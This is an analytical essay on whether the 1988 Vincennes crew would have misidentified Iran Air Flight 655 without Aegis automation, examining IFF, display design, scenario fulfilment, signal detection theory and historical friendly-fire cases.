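# Human and machine errors in military threat identification: would the 1988 airliner have been misidentified without automated radar support?

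## What is being compared when people and machines identify threats?

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its scheduled run from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. The ship's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily while sailors at the consoles reported that it was descending. Would a crew without Aegis have made the same mistake?

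Suspicion first fell on Aegis. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described Navy officers who had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit the system, until leaked findings blamed its operators. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that no equipment fault had contributed. Finding that the radar worked and that sailors misreported its data does not establish whether sailors with a plainer radar would have done better, because the answer depends on which system Aegis is compared with.

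### From radar echo to firing key

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. It begins with detection. A radar sends out pulses, and an echo gives the object's distance and bearing but little else. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, a conventional radar's pulses are many metres long, which is too long to pick out the features of an aeroplane, so the target appears as a blob. Radar operators on the Vincennes could not judge the size of a contact.

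The computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, a running record of one object that includes a track number, position, course, speed and altitude. Anything the crew later learns about that object has to be matched to the right track.

The ship next queries the aircraft by radio, using an IFF (identification friend or foe) system. It transmits a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines which type of reply the aircraft's transponder sends. A gap of five microseconds requests a Mode II reply, which is military, and a gap of eight requests Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. The transponder replies with pulses that represent one of 4,096 codes. A further mode encrypts both the query and the reply, and a correct reply in that mode is good evidence that the aircraft is a friend. The lack of a reply proves much less, because the aircraft may be an enemy, a neutral,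 or a friend with a broken transponder. Airliners cannot send the encrypted reply, and any fighter can imitate the Mode III code that they do send. US forces in the Gulf had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes I, II and III and at times follow commercial routes.

Operators also consider an aircraft's height, speed, climb or descent, distance from the centre of an airway, and fit with the airline timetable. Each of these clues slightly changes the odds that the aircraft is a threat. In the Gulf, some of them helped very little, because airways covered at least half of the navigable water and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late from an airfield that fighters also used.

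The ship can also call the aircraft on the distress frequencies. A reply or a turn away removes much of the doubt about the aircraft's intent. A pilot who stays silent may be hostile, busy with air traffic control, or unaware that the call is for him. The investigators thought the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described how a person, a computer or both combine several sources, each with some probability of being right, into one of four labels: friendly, hostile, neutral or don't know. Whether anyone fires also depends on the rules of engagement, and the hard part of those rules is how to treat "don't know". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Navy fighter pilots guarding an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show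 that it is friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage. Fighter pilots defending a wide area, with further defences behind them, wait for positive evidence of an enemy, so they could hold fire on the same evidence that would lead the carrier's defenders to shoot.

### Sensing, displaying, classifying, firing

*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of automation, in which mechanical or electrical devices replace human organs of observation, decision or effort. Sheridan's scale has ten levels. At level one the computer offers no help. At level five it suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves, at level six the operator has a limited time to veto the action, and at level ten the computer acts and ignores the operator.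 A warship can operate at several of these levels at once, so it helps to split identification into four tasks that a machine might take over: sensing the object, displaying the sensor data, classifying the object, and firing.

In 1988 Aegis detected and displayed aircraft but did not determine their type. Its radar picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, and its computers sent the track to large screens and to smaller read-outs at the consoles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which he called a matter for human judgement. One operator entered the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, and another attached the F-14 tag that appeared on the large screen. People also made the decision to fire. The captain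 turned a key, and a console operator pressed the button that authorised the launch. One of the ship's close-in guns, built for last-ditch defence, was in automatic mode during the engagement, but with "hold fire" on.

In 1988, no computer had the job of deciding whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter, so any blame placed on the equipment must concern how it gathered or presented the data. By contrast, the software in Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, also classified tracks, and Hawley and colleagues attribute friendly-fire losses in the Gulf wars to misclassified tracks.

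Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by overlooking something it did not flag. Following an aid that is right 99 times in 100 is reasonable and is not automation bias, even though it will occasionally lead to an error. An officer who believes a colleague's shouted altitude, when the correct figure is on the display in front of him, does not show automation bias either, because he has relied on the machine too little.

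### Four meanings of "without automated support"

People who argue about 1988 have at least four different substitutes for Aegis in mind, often without saying which.

Taken literally, the question is whether the same crew, in the same fight, would have misidentified the airliner with cruder displays. The gunboats, the warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend and the rules of engagement would all be unchanged. Nobody can run that experiment, so there is only informed opinion. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the team would probably have acted no differently.

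An easier comparison is with another crew that had simpler equipment. The frigate Sides, which had no Aegis, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner, and her captain judged it no threat. His judgment is evidence that the error was avoidable, but only weak evidence about Aegis. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, as the Vincennes was, and her captain's reasons included how the aircraft would pass his own ship. Differences in equipment, crew, the aircraft's path relative to each ship, or involvement in combat could each explain the different judgments.

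Some defenders of automation imagine acting on the machine's data alone. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry for the US Department of Defense, concluded that a captain with no source except the combat system "might not have engaged". This thought experiment removes the crew's spoken reports but keeps the machine, so if it supports anything, it supports more automation. The data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a Mode III code, but also that it was heading for the ship, and it had answered no calls. The thought experiment leaves out that somebody still has to decide, on the spot or in advance, what to do about such an aircraft.

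The comparison can also include people who have only their eyes and a radio. Hawley and colleagues describe air defence crews of the gun era as finding targets by sight and sound and firing at whatever threatened them. Visibility around the Vincennes was an estimated 8 to 10 miles, and the ship fired its missiles when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away, so a lookout could hardly have recognised it in time. The investigators considered visual identification unfeasible because no fighters were on patrol to go and look. But a crew with only eyes and radio would have had no missile to fire at that distance. Removing this much equipment protects an airliner at 13,000 feet, but it also removes the ship's defence against a real F-14.

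### Measuring the errors

"Fewer errors" can mean fewer false alarms or fewer misses, whichever substitute one picks. A false alarm treats a harmless or friendly object as hostile, and a miss treats a hostile object as harmless. The misidentification of Flight 655 was a false alarm. The error aboard the US frigate Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft hit by mistake in May 1987, was closer to a miss. After that attack, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement and a reminder that they did not have to wait for the first shot.

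A crew that fires at everything never misses an enemy, and a crew that never fires never kills an airliner. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in radar research, separates how well an observer tells objects apart from how ready the observer is to call one hostile. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of hostile objects that the observer calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the observer calls hostile. Sensitivity, written d′, is

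d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and the criterion, c, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) about 1.28, z(0.1) about −1.28. The formulas assume that the evidence from hostile and from harmless objects forms two normal curves of equal width. Then d′ is the distance between their peaks, and c is the distance of the observer's cut-off from the midpoint. A positive c means that the observer demands a lot of evidence before saying "hostile", a negative c that a little will do.

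A hypothetical observer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of 0. If the same observer were in danger, the rates might rise to 97% and 25%. Sensitivity would still be about 2.56, but the criterion would fall to −0.60. The observer would distinguish hostile from harmless aircraft as well as before but would call two and a half times as many harmless aircraft hostile.

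The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point without formulas. A shooter who feels safe waits until he is nearly certain that the target is an enemy, but one who feels in grave danger may hold his fire only if he is highly confident that it is not. The Defense Science Board applied this reasoning to a commander's rules for opening fire. Forbidding all fire prevents friendly-fire deaths but leads to heavy losses to the enemy, while permitting fire at everything does the reverse. Total losses are lowest somewhere between these extremes, and choosing that point means setting a criterion. Better identification raises sensitivity, so the commander can loosen the rules and still lose fewer people. An aid that only makes a crew more cautious also reduces false alarms, so anyone who counts only false alarms will mistake it for better identification.

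How strict the criterion should be depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are hostile. In another invented example, 1,010 aircraft approach a ship and 10 of them are hostile. An automated aid cuts the crew's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% and leaves the hit rate at 90%.

| | Crew alone | Crew with aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile aircraft called hostile (of 10) | 9 | 9 |
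| Harmless aircraft called hostile (of 1,000) | 100 | 50 |
| Share of "hostile" calls that are wrong | 92% | 85% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.56 | 2.93 |

The aid prevents 50 harmless aircraft from being labeled "hostile", but 50 of the 59 remaining "hostile" labels are still false. For a "hostile" label to have an even chance of being right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. If half of the aircraft had been hostile, only about 5% of the "hostile" labels would have been wrong with the same aid.

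The theory also gives a rule for the cut-off. To keep the expected cost of errors down, an observer should say "hostile" only when the evidence is more probable from a hostile object than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

(harmless share ÷ hostile share) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If there are 100 harmless aircraft for each hostile one, and both errors are equally bad, firing is justified only when the evidence is 100 times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. In the same situation, a captain who thinks a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm can fire on evidence that is equally likely either way. Much of the dispute over what was reasonable in 1988 is about the ratio of harmless to hostile aircraft and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and radar cannot measure the second.

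An aid's place in the identification process also matters. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that eyes and common sense already prevent most potential friendly fire, so a device with 90% reliability would be adequate as a last check but disastrous as a replacement for them.

### Why a count of shootdowns is not an error rate

A false-alarm rate is the share of harmless aircraft that a crew took for hostile, so calculating it requires a count of all the harmless aircraft the crew had to judge, including those it correctly left alone. Correct identifications are rarely recorded. The US Department of Defense put commercial traffic over the Gulf at more than 1,000 flights a week. For the month before the shootdown, it counted 150 radio challenges by US ships, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Airliners therefore received 1.3% of the challenges. This is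 not a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the airliners that were never challenged and because a crew could challenge an aircraft before deciding whether it was hostile.

Figures on fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, have the same defect. They leave out the occasions when a gunner had a friendly vehicle in his sights and did not fire, so they can't measure human or machine accuracy. This is true whether the deaths are compared with a country's own losses or with the enemy's. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, which was 24% of US combat deaths but equal to well under 1% of the 20,000 or more enemy killed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the share of a country's own casualties was the better measure for wars whose outcome is hardly in doubt.

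Misses are harder still to count, since an enemy who passes unrecognised and does nothing may never be recorded. Equipment also affects both the number of errors and the number of aircraft a crew has to judge. Long-range radar detects far more aircraft than a lookout would ever see, so a ship with Aegis could make more mistakes in a year than a ship without it and still make fewer per aircraft.

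## Did the design of the equipment help cause the 1988 errors?

Equipment can work as designed and still mislead the people who use it. US Department of Defense investigators cleared Aegis of any fault but still asked the Navy to look again at the large screens, the IFF controls and an overloaded voice circuit. The crew wrongly believed that the aircraft had sent a military IFF code, when Flight 655 sent only the Mode III code 6760, and towards the end several of them also wrongly believed that it was descending. They had about seven minutes between first radar contact and launch to notice either mistake.

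### A military reply from the wrong place

The Aegis system on the Vincennes automatically queried aircraft for IFF replies every minute and matched each reply to a track. An operator could also send queries by hand from a separate unit, the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from a chosen span of distances called the range gate. The system did not always match those replies to a track, so the operator had to remember where the gate was set.

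As the airliner left the runway, the ship's identification supervisor selected its symbol on his screen and set the gate over Bandar Abbas. He left the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol followed the airliner, but the gate stayed over the airfield because he could move it only by hand. A military transponder on the airfield could therefore answer his query while he was looking at the airliner's symbol. He saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit.

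The airfield was 47 nautical miles away, normally too far for a ship to pick up a transponder on the ground. That morning, a layer of air reaching about 485 feet above the sea formed a duct, which traps radio waves and carries them past the horizon. Military analysts concluded that the duct greatly extended the range of radar and IFF signals.

The evidence for most of this chain is good. The ship's tapes recorded what the supervisor had selected and for how long, and anyone can check that the unit's gate is fixed. Which aircraft sent the reply is guesswork. The investigators thought that an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport on the ground could have sent it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, says that it was most likely an F-14. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, said only that a military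 aircraft on the ground was a plausible source. The IFF antenna also had a small defect. A maintenance check found that one of its 16 phase shifters, which steer the beam, had no power, and this could have let in occasional replies from the wrong direction.

The stray reply picked up through the range gate may have confirmed a suspicion, already circulating among the crew, that the aircraft was an F-14. Several people in the combat information centre, the room where the crew watched the sensor displays and prepared engagement decisions, remembered hearing "F-14" from the compartment where specialists analysed intercepted signals, at about the time the airliner first appeared. The specialist on duty denied reporting one, but the investigators thought the alert had probably come from there and that, even if it hadn't, the crew believed it had.

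The automatic channel got this right, as Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. The mistake came in through the manual channel. A crew on a plainer ship with only a manual IFF unit could have made the same mistake, and would have had no automatic record to contradict it. The investigators recommended more automation, in the form of a setting that would make the gate follow whichever track the operator had selected.

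### One number, two aircraft

Ships and aircraft in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link, and each object was supposed to have one common number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. About a minute later, the frigate Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The computer on the Vincennes matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, later told Dotterway, who examined the case in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), that nothing alerted the operators to the change.

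About three minutes later, the British warship Manchester joined the link and sent a track, numbered 4474, for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east. Rogers identified it as a descending American A-6. He said that he had asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away, and that an operator had typed the four digits on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The answer correctly described the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, instead of the airliner.

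Cox presents this exchange as established fact. Roberts and Dotterway, in *The Vincennes incident*, are more careful and call the mix-up of track numbers "one possible explanation" for the confusion over the flight path. The official investigators had concluded that no track crossover, meaning two aircraft carrying the same number at once, occurred on the data link. They had looked for a second holder of 4131 and found none. But Rogers's account doesn't require two aircraft to have shared a number at the same time. Even if the link worked perfectly, someone who remembered the old number could have asked about the wrong aircraft after the computer reassigned it.

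The tapes support part of the story. They show that at 06:52 GMT, about two minutes before the launch, an operator at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds. The table compares what he would have seen with the airliner's actual movements and with what two other operators remembered.

| | Altitude | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 655 at 06:52 | 8,400 to 10,000 feet, climbing | about 360 knots |
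| Distant aircraft numbered 4474 at 06:52 | 11,900 feet | 448 knots |
| Flight 655 at 06:54 | 12,370 feet, climbing | 380 knots |
| Two operators' recollections of the engagement | 7,800 feet | 445 and 450 knots |
| Flight 655 falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit | 7,800 feet | not given |

The remembered speeds are far too high for the airliner and almost exactly right for the other aircraft. This match is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that somebody did hear speeds from the wrong track. The remembered altitude fits neither aircraft before the launch.

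Rogers's version fits poorly with the timing. The computer dropped the second 4474 at about 06:53:45, forty seconds after the operator's query, and the investigators found that the altitudes passed to the captain had been correct until about then. The keypad query therefore cannot have supplied the stream of false altitudes in the final half-minute, though it might have suggested a descent. Five seconds is also a short time to see an altitude fall, and the same read-out would have given the distance as 110 miles. Dotterway could find no statement taken from the operator by the investigators, and nobody recorded the internal circuit on which Rogers would have asked his question.

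Dotterway tried to settle the matter with statistics. She compared 18 altitudes recalled by 12 crew members with the tape data. Most of the recollections were within 2,000 feet of the true altitude until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and the gap then grew to as much as 7,000 feet. She interpreted this as evidence of two aircraft, one climbing and one descending. In the tape data, the correlation between altitude and distance is −0.997 without the reading for 4474 but only −0.29 with it. This shows that 4474 was a different aircraft, which nobody disputes, but not that a dozen people were looking at it. The inquiry's timeline lists only one console calling it up in those minutes. False memories of a single aircraft would also produce the pattern she found in the recollections.

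The renumbering is still the most likely example of an error that automation created. A ship that kept its own plot, with no data link and no computer reassigning numbers, could not have confused the airliner with a jet 110 miles away in this way. Rogers called it one piece of the puzzle, which seems about right on this evidence.

### An altitude without a direction

The captain and his senior officers sat before four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed every track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show a track's current altitude. To see it, an officer had to select the track and look at a small read-out on his console, which listed altitude among a dozen or so other items, including identity, course, speed, bearing and distance. The investigators did not mention a rate of climb in their description of the read-out. To find out whether an aircraft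 was climbing, the officer had to remember its altitude and compare it with a later reading.

Crist thought that a quick look at the read-out would have shown the captain's air-defence adviser that the altitude was increasing. A single look would have shown the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, though even that would have helped. The crew member who reported the descent said the aircraft was dropping 1,000 feet per mile, and an officer who saw a reading above 12,000 feet would have had good reason to doubt him.

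The numbers were also easy to mix up. Between 15 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed from about 11,000 to nearly 13,000 feet. Its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were therefore both close to 12, but only the distance was falling. The investigators considered it "entirely possible" that the crew member called out only distances and his listeners took them for altitudes, or that he misread one figure for the other. Either mistake would make his listeners think the airliner was diving, even though the display was correct. The circuit wasn't recorded, so the specific mistake is a guess, but the display was certainly weak in this respect. The investigators asked for an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Admiral Crowe added that the screens should also show "ascending" or "descending".

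The consoles also distracted operators who might otherwise have checked the track. The tapes show one operator pressing a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, without effect, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator, whom Crist described as inexperienced, was one of the people best placed to notice that the aircraft was climbing, but he spent the last minute struggling with buttons. He kept pressing "engage" while the console prompted him to select a weapon, and he found the right button three seconds after the captain had turned the firing key. His inexperience may explain this as well as the console's design does.

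### A label that everyone could see

Operators could attach a tag of up to 24 characters to any symbol on the large screens. Shortly after the report of a Mode II reply, one of them tagged the airliner "F-14". The screens now showed as fact an identification based on a momentary reading on one man's IFF unit, and a tag that short has little room for where the information came from or how doubtful it was.

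As the label on the aircraft changed, so did the ship's radio warnings. On the military distress frequency, the crew first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter", and finally an "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who happened to hear the last warning would have had no reason to think it was meant for him, although the warnings on the civil distress frequency continued to address an unknown aircraft. The captain's air-defence adviser also reported an inbound F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf and had no usable live data link to check the report.

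The label remained even after the crew received evidence against it. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers making the decisions, queried the aircraft again after the Mode II report and received only Mode III. Another crew member saw the altitude rising, jumped up and told Captain Rogers "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Aegis could not show that doubt beside the tag unless somebody typed in a question mark.

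Many people would have known of the F-14 identification without the tag, because they had already heard the supervisor announce it. A grease-pencil board would have spread the same error, though more slowly. The F-14 identification reached the Sides by radio, and her captain still judged the aircraft harmless, so the label did not determine everyone's conclusion. Crowe doubted that the label had changed the outcome, but he still recommended a more formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners fly, which suggests that he thought the label had been too easy to apply.

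### The rival explanation: scenario fulfilment

None of these mechanisms fully accounts for the reports of a descent, which Crowe called by far the most puzzling mistake. The investigators turned to a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed. The two specialists attributed the reports to scenario fulfilment. The tactical information coordinator was convinced that he was tracking an F-14 on an attack run, and he appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. He also thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak, so he took on a leading role himself. He called out updates at every pause on the circuit so that officers busy with the gunboats would not forget the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

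The theory that expectation distorted what the crew perceived fits the direction of the errors. The wrong altitudes, speeds and codes all made the aircraft look more like an attacker, whereas random misreadings would have made it look harmless some of the time. The theory fits the timing less well. The crew had the F-14 label about three minutes before the altitude reports went wrong, so if expectation was distorting perception, it did not affect those reports for most of the engagement. A defender of the theory can answer that the crew would expect a dive only near the end of an attack run, but then almost any timing would confirm the theory. The investigators wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

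Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief. Their support would be strong evidence if each had read a descending altitude for himself, but Crowe was not sure that they had, and the details justify his doubt. One man who reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet sat at a console with no altitude read-out, so he must have heard it from someone. Several others remembered the same altitude, 7,800 feet. The investigators found that one of these memories matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreck was falling towards the sea. Some of the crew had probably seen this descent and later remembered it as happening before the launch.

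The recorded radio warnings support the same conclusion. In them, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. The operator who broadcast on the military frequency later remembered that the aircraft had begun to descend between 25 and 20 miles from the ship, but a colleague's warning at 20 miles gave its altitude as 10,000 feet. The crew were reading the displays correctly at that stage, and their memories changed afterwards.

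This leaves the coordinator as perhaps the only source of the descent reports before the launch, and their timing is uncertain. He testified that he had reported a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. According to the tapes, the airliner was still between 11 and 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered correctly, his warnings came too late to influence the decision. But the investigators placed the first warning 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive.

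Scenario fulfilment and poor design could both have contributed to the errors, though writers on the case tend to choose between them. Expectations are more likely to mislead viewers who have to work out for themselves whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. An arrow marked "climbing" on the large screen would have been much harder to misremember or contradict than a number on a small one.

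### Did the crew defer to the computer?

Captain Rogers's air-defence adviser told the inquiry he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators, thought them reliable, and passed on what they told him without looking at the read-out in front of him. Rogers did not usually use his own read-out either, because he considered his operators better trained to interpret it. The adviser's testimony contradicts a popular account, told by the writer P. W. Singer and others, in which the sailors trusted the computer over their own judgement. That account would make 1988 a textbook case of automation bias.

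Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft for the crew. Its software could raise alerts about incoming aircraft, but none triggered an alert during the engagement. Relying on the absence of alerts would have made a crew less wary, and the risk would have been missing a real threat. This crew instead mistook an airliner for a threat because they believed what their colleagues reported, even though their own consoles showed the correct altitude.

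The error at the IFF unit was closer to misplaced trust in a machine. The supervisor assumed that a reply inside the gate came from the aircraft he had selected. If Rogers is right about the track number, the keypad query was a similar case. In both, the equipment responded correctly to a different query from the one the operator thought he had made. The operator misunderstood what the equipment was doing, rather than believing its conclusions too readily. Better training or a linked gate would address that problem, but a general warning to distrust computers would not.

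The clearest deference to Aegis came from people outside the Vincennes. The investigators listed confidence in the system's capability among Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The Vincennes did have the better radar picture, but the F-14 identification he had heard by radio came from its crew. He might have shared his assessment if the ship had been less celebrated.

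That silence fits the argument of Gene Rochlin, a scholar of large technical organisations. He treated the shootdown as a failure of control in a complex system, which "human error" does not explain. Dotterway reached a similar conclusion. She found many contributing causes and thought the most important was a lack of negative feedback, the signals that push a system back when it drifts off course. Rogers had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, and the investigators found that this reduced the anti-air warfare coordinator to little more than a console operator. It also gave the captain's adviser a radio to talk on while he was supposed to be assessing the aircraft. Crist thought the new coordinator's inexperience had deprived the ship of a second check on the reports. The internal voice circuit, intended for a few senior positions, had so many extra users that it degraded and the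 crew had to switch to another.

This kind of account explains why so many small errors went uncorrected better than a search for one culprit does. It is much harder to test than the range-gate explanation, because investigators who look for missing checks will find them after almost any accident in a large organisation. It also does not show whether a ship without Aegis would have misidentified the airliner. Such a ship would have had no renumbered track and no large-screen tag, but its crew would still have passed altitudes by voice, during a gunfight, to a captain who was watching the boats.

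## How often do people misidentify targets without automated help?

There are few good measurements of how often people misidentify targets without automated help, and they are old. In two US Army field tests, one in 1965 and one in the mid-1980s, soldiers on the ground identified low-flying aircraft by eye in clear desert air. Neither test measured how well pilots identify aircraft, and the soldiers were not under fire. But unlike battle records, the tests produced a count of the aircraft that people identified correctly.

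### Twelve missile teams and 27 observers

Johnson, Barber and Lockhart (1988), in *The Effect of Target Background and Aspect Angle on Performance*, ran 12 two-man teams through 20 trials each with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile. The targets were one-seventh-scale jets that flew attack runs and one-fifth-scale helicopters that rose from behind sand dunes for 40 seconds at the equivalent of 3 km. The team chief studied each aircraft through binoculars and called it friendly or hostile. His gunner could send an IFF query, but the researchers had set the unit to always return "unknown", so the teams had to identify aircraft by sight. Their orders allowed them to fire only at aircraft they had positively identified as hostile.

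The trials with single helicopters give the clearest results, because they used a friendly type (the American Cobra) and a hostile type (the Soviet Mi-8) equally often. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Friendly Cobra (48 trials) | Hostile Mi-8 (48 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called friendly | 32 | 4 |
| Called hostile | 11 | 42 |
| Not identified | 5 | 2 |
| Fired on | 10 | 42 |

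When the teams made an identification, they called 26% of the friendly helicopters hostile and 9% of the hostile ones friendly. This gives a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a criterion of about −0.35, which indicates a bias towards "hostile". The bias was strongest when the helicopter was hardest to see. Of the seven Cobras they identified head-on against terrain, they wrongly called four hostile, but they got all 12 right when the Cobra was side-on against the sky.

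With only 43 calls on friendly helicopters, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 15% or 40%. The experiment's design may also have raised the rate. Hostile aircraft appeared in 12 of each team's 20 trials. The IFF query always returned "unknown", whereas a real friend would usually have answered it, so a chief might have taken the "unknown" as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. With a hundred harmless aircraft for every hostile one, the same error rates would have made 97% of the "hostile" calls wrong, though people who expect few enemies probably demand more evidence.

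The teams did worse with the friendly F-16 jets, calling 60% of them hostile, which is no better than guessing. That figure deserves less weight because the researchers later replaced the F-16 model with a more realistic one. The teams did much better with the hostile MiG-27s, calling 87% of them hostile.

The rule that teams wait for a positive visual identification also left them little time to fire. On average they identified jets at 3.4 km against the sky and 2.3 km against terrain, and a jet at 600 knots covers 3.4 km in 11 seconds. Of the 48 hostile jets, 44 got within 1.5 km, close enough to release their weapons, before a team could shoot them down. The rule should have protected friendly aircraft, but the teams still fired on a fifth of the friendly helicopters.

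In the earlier test, observers made fewer errors when they looked for longer. Wright (1966), in *The Performance of Ground Observers in Detecting, Recognizing, and Estimating Range*, had 27 soldiers watch real aircraft approach at low altitude. Visibility was usually above 90 miles, and a monitor told each man roughly where to look. Each man named the aircraft type tentatively as soon as he could, and again when he was sure. The observers had an even chance of having tentatively identified a jet by the time it was 6.5 km away, and of having positively identified it by about 3.25 km. A jet at 400 knots covers the distance between those points in about 16 seconds. Tentative identifications of jets were wrong 13.8% of the time, and positive ones 2.4% of the time. For slower propeller aircraft, the error rate fell from 36% to just over 10%.

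Wright wanted an upper limit on how well people can identify aircraft by eye, and the test conditions were easy. Only one class of aircraft flew in any hour, so an observer looking at a jet had three types to choose from, and he had already watched 27 practice passes by jets. All the aircraft were American, so the test could not measure how often observers mistake a harmless aircraft for an enemy one.

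In both tests, observers could confidently identify a jet by sight at roughly 3 km, but the Vincennes fired at more than 18 km. Even though an Airbus is larger, Captain Rogers couldn't have identified it by sight at that distance. The error rates measured in the desert are therefore only indirectly relevant to his case. They show that trained people who cannot see an aircraft well tend to guess that it is an enemy.

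### Whose eyes?

A modern crew without its equipment would not have the same visual recognition skills as a crew of 1943. During the Second World War, soldiers were given playing cards with aircraft silhouettes on them, and the British toured real aircraft so that ground troops could practise. *Need for Visual Aircraft Recognition*, a US Army training text, partly attributes the skill's decline after 1945 to reliance on electronic identification. In 2017 the Army still called visual recognition a basic skill and warned that soldiers "cannot blindly depend on automation", in a manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

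Drone operators now have the same problem. Two American soldiers, Melfi and David, write in an Army artillery bulletin that US troops in Europe often label Soviet-designed vehicles as enemy because they look familiar, although NATO allies use them too. They report increasing cases of misidentification but give no rate in their opening account. As in the Stinger results, people seem to match a shape to the enemy they have trained against.

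How often people misidentify targets without automated help therefore depends on how much they practice without it. A crew that lost its automated display would probably do worse than a crew that had never had one, partly because the automation had reduced its practice. No test here measures the size of that effect.

### Sicily in 1943 and northern Iraq in 1994

On 11 July 1943, 144 American transport aircraft left Tunisia with 2,000 paratroops to reinforce the beachhead in Sicily. Commanders had told the fleet and the troops ashore that the transports were coming. But German bombers had attacked the beachhead a few hours before, and when the transports crossed the coast at 1,000 feet, a lone machine-gunner opened fire. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, discipline then collapsed and everyone on the ground joined in. Gunners shot down 23 transports and damaged 37, and 141 paratroops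 and aircrew died. A destroyer fired on transports that had come down in the sea. Two days later, anti-aircraft fire from ships and the ground hit more than half of the transports carrying British paratroops to another part of the island.

Sicily is one of the few cases in which the number of friendly aircraft is known. Gunfire hit 60 out of 144, or 42%. This is not a false-alarm rate, because the gunners did not judge the aircraft one at a time. One man fired, and others seem to have treated his firing as an identification. Better eyesight would have helped only if the gunners had stopped to identify the aircraft before firing. The Office of Technology Assessment classifies the incident as a failure of fire discipline, which it treats separately from misidentification.

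On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had first flown past the helicopters to look at them. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds", a Soviet-built attack helicopter.

The fighter pilots made this decision with IFF equipment and the support of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft. The helicopters were sending the wrong Mode I code for that zone, so the fighters' query in that mode failed. The encrypted query produced a friendly reply only for a moment, and the Air Force did not establish why. The AWACS crew, who should have kept track of friendly aircraft in the area, did not warn the pilots about the Black Hawks. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review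 by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Air Force's accident report focused on command and control problems of this kind.

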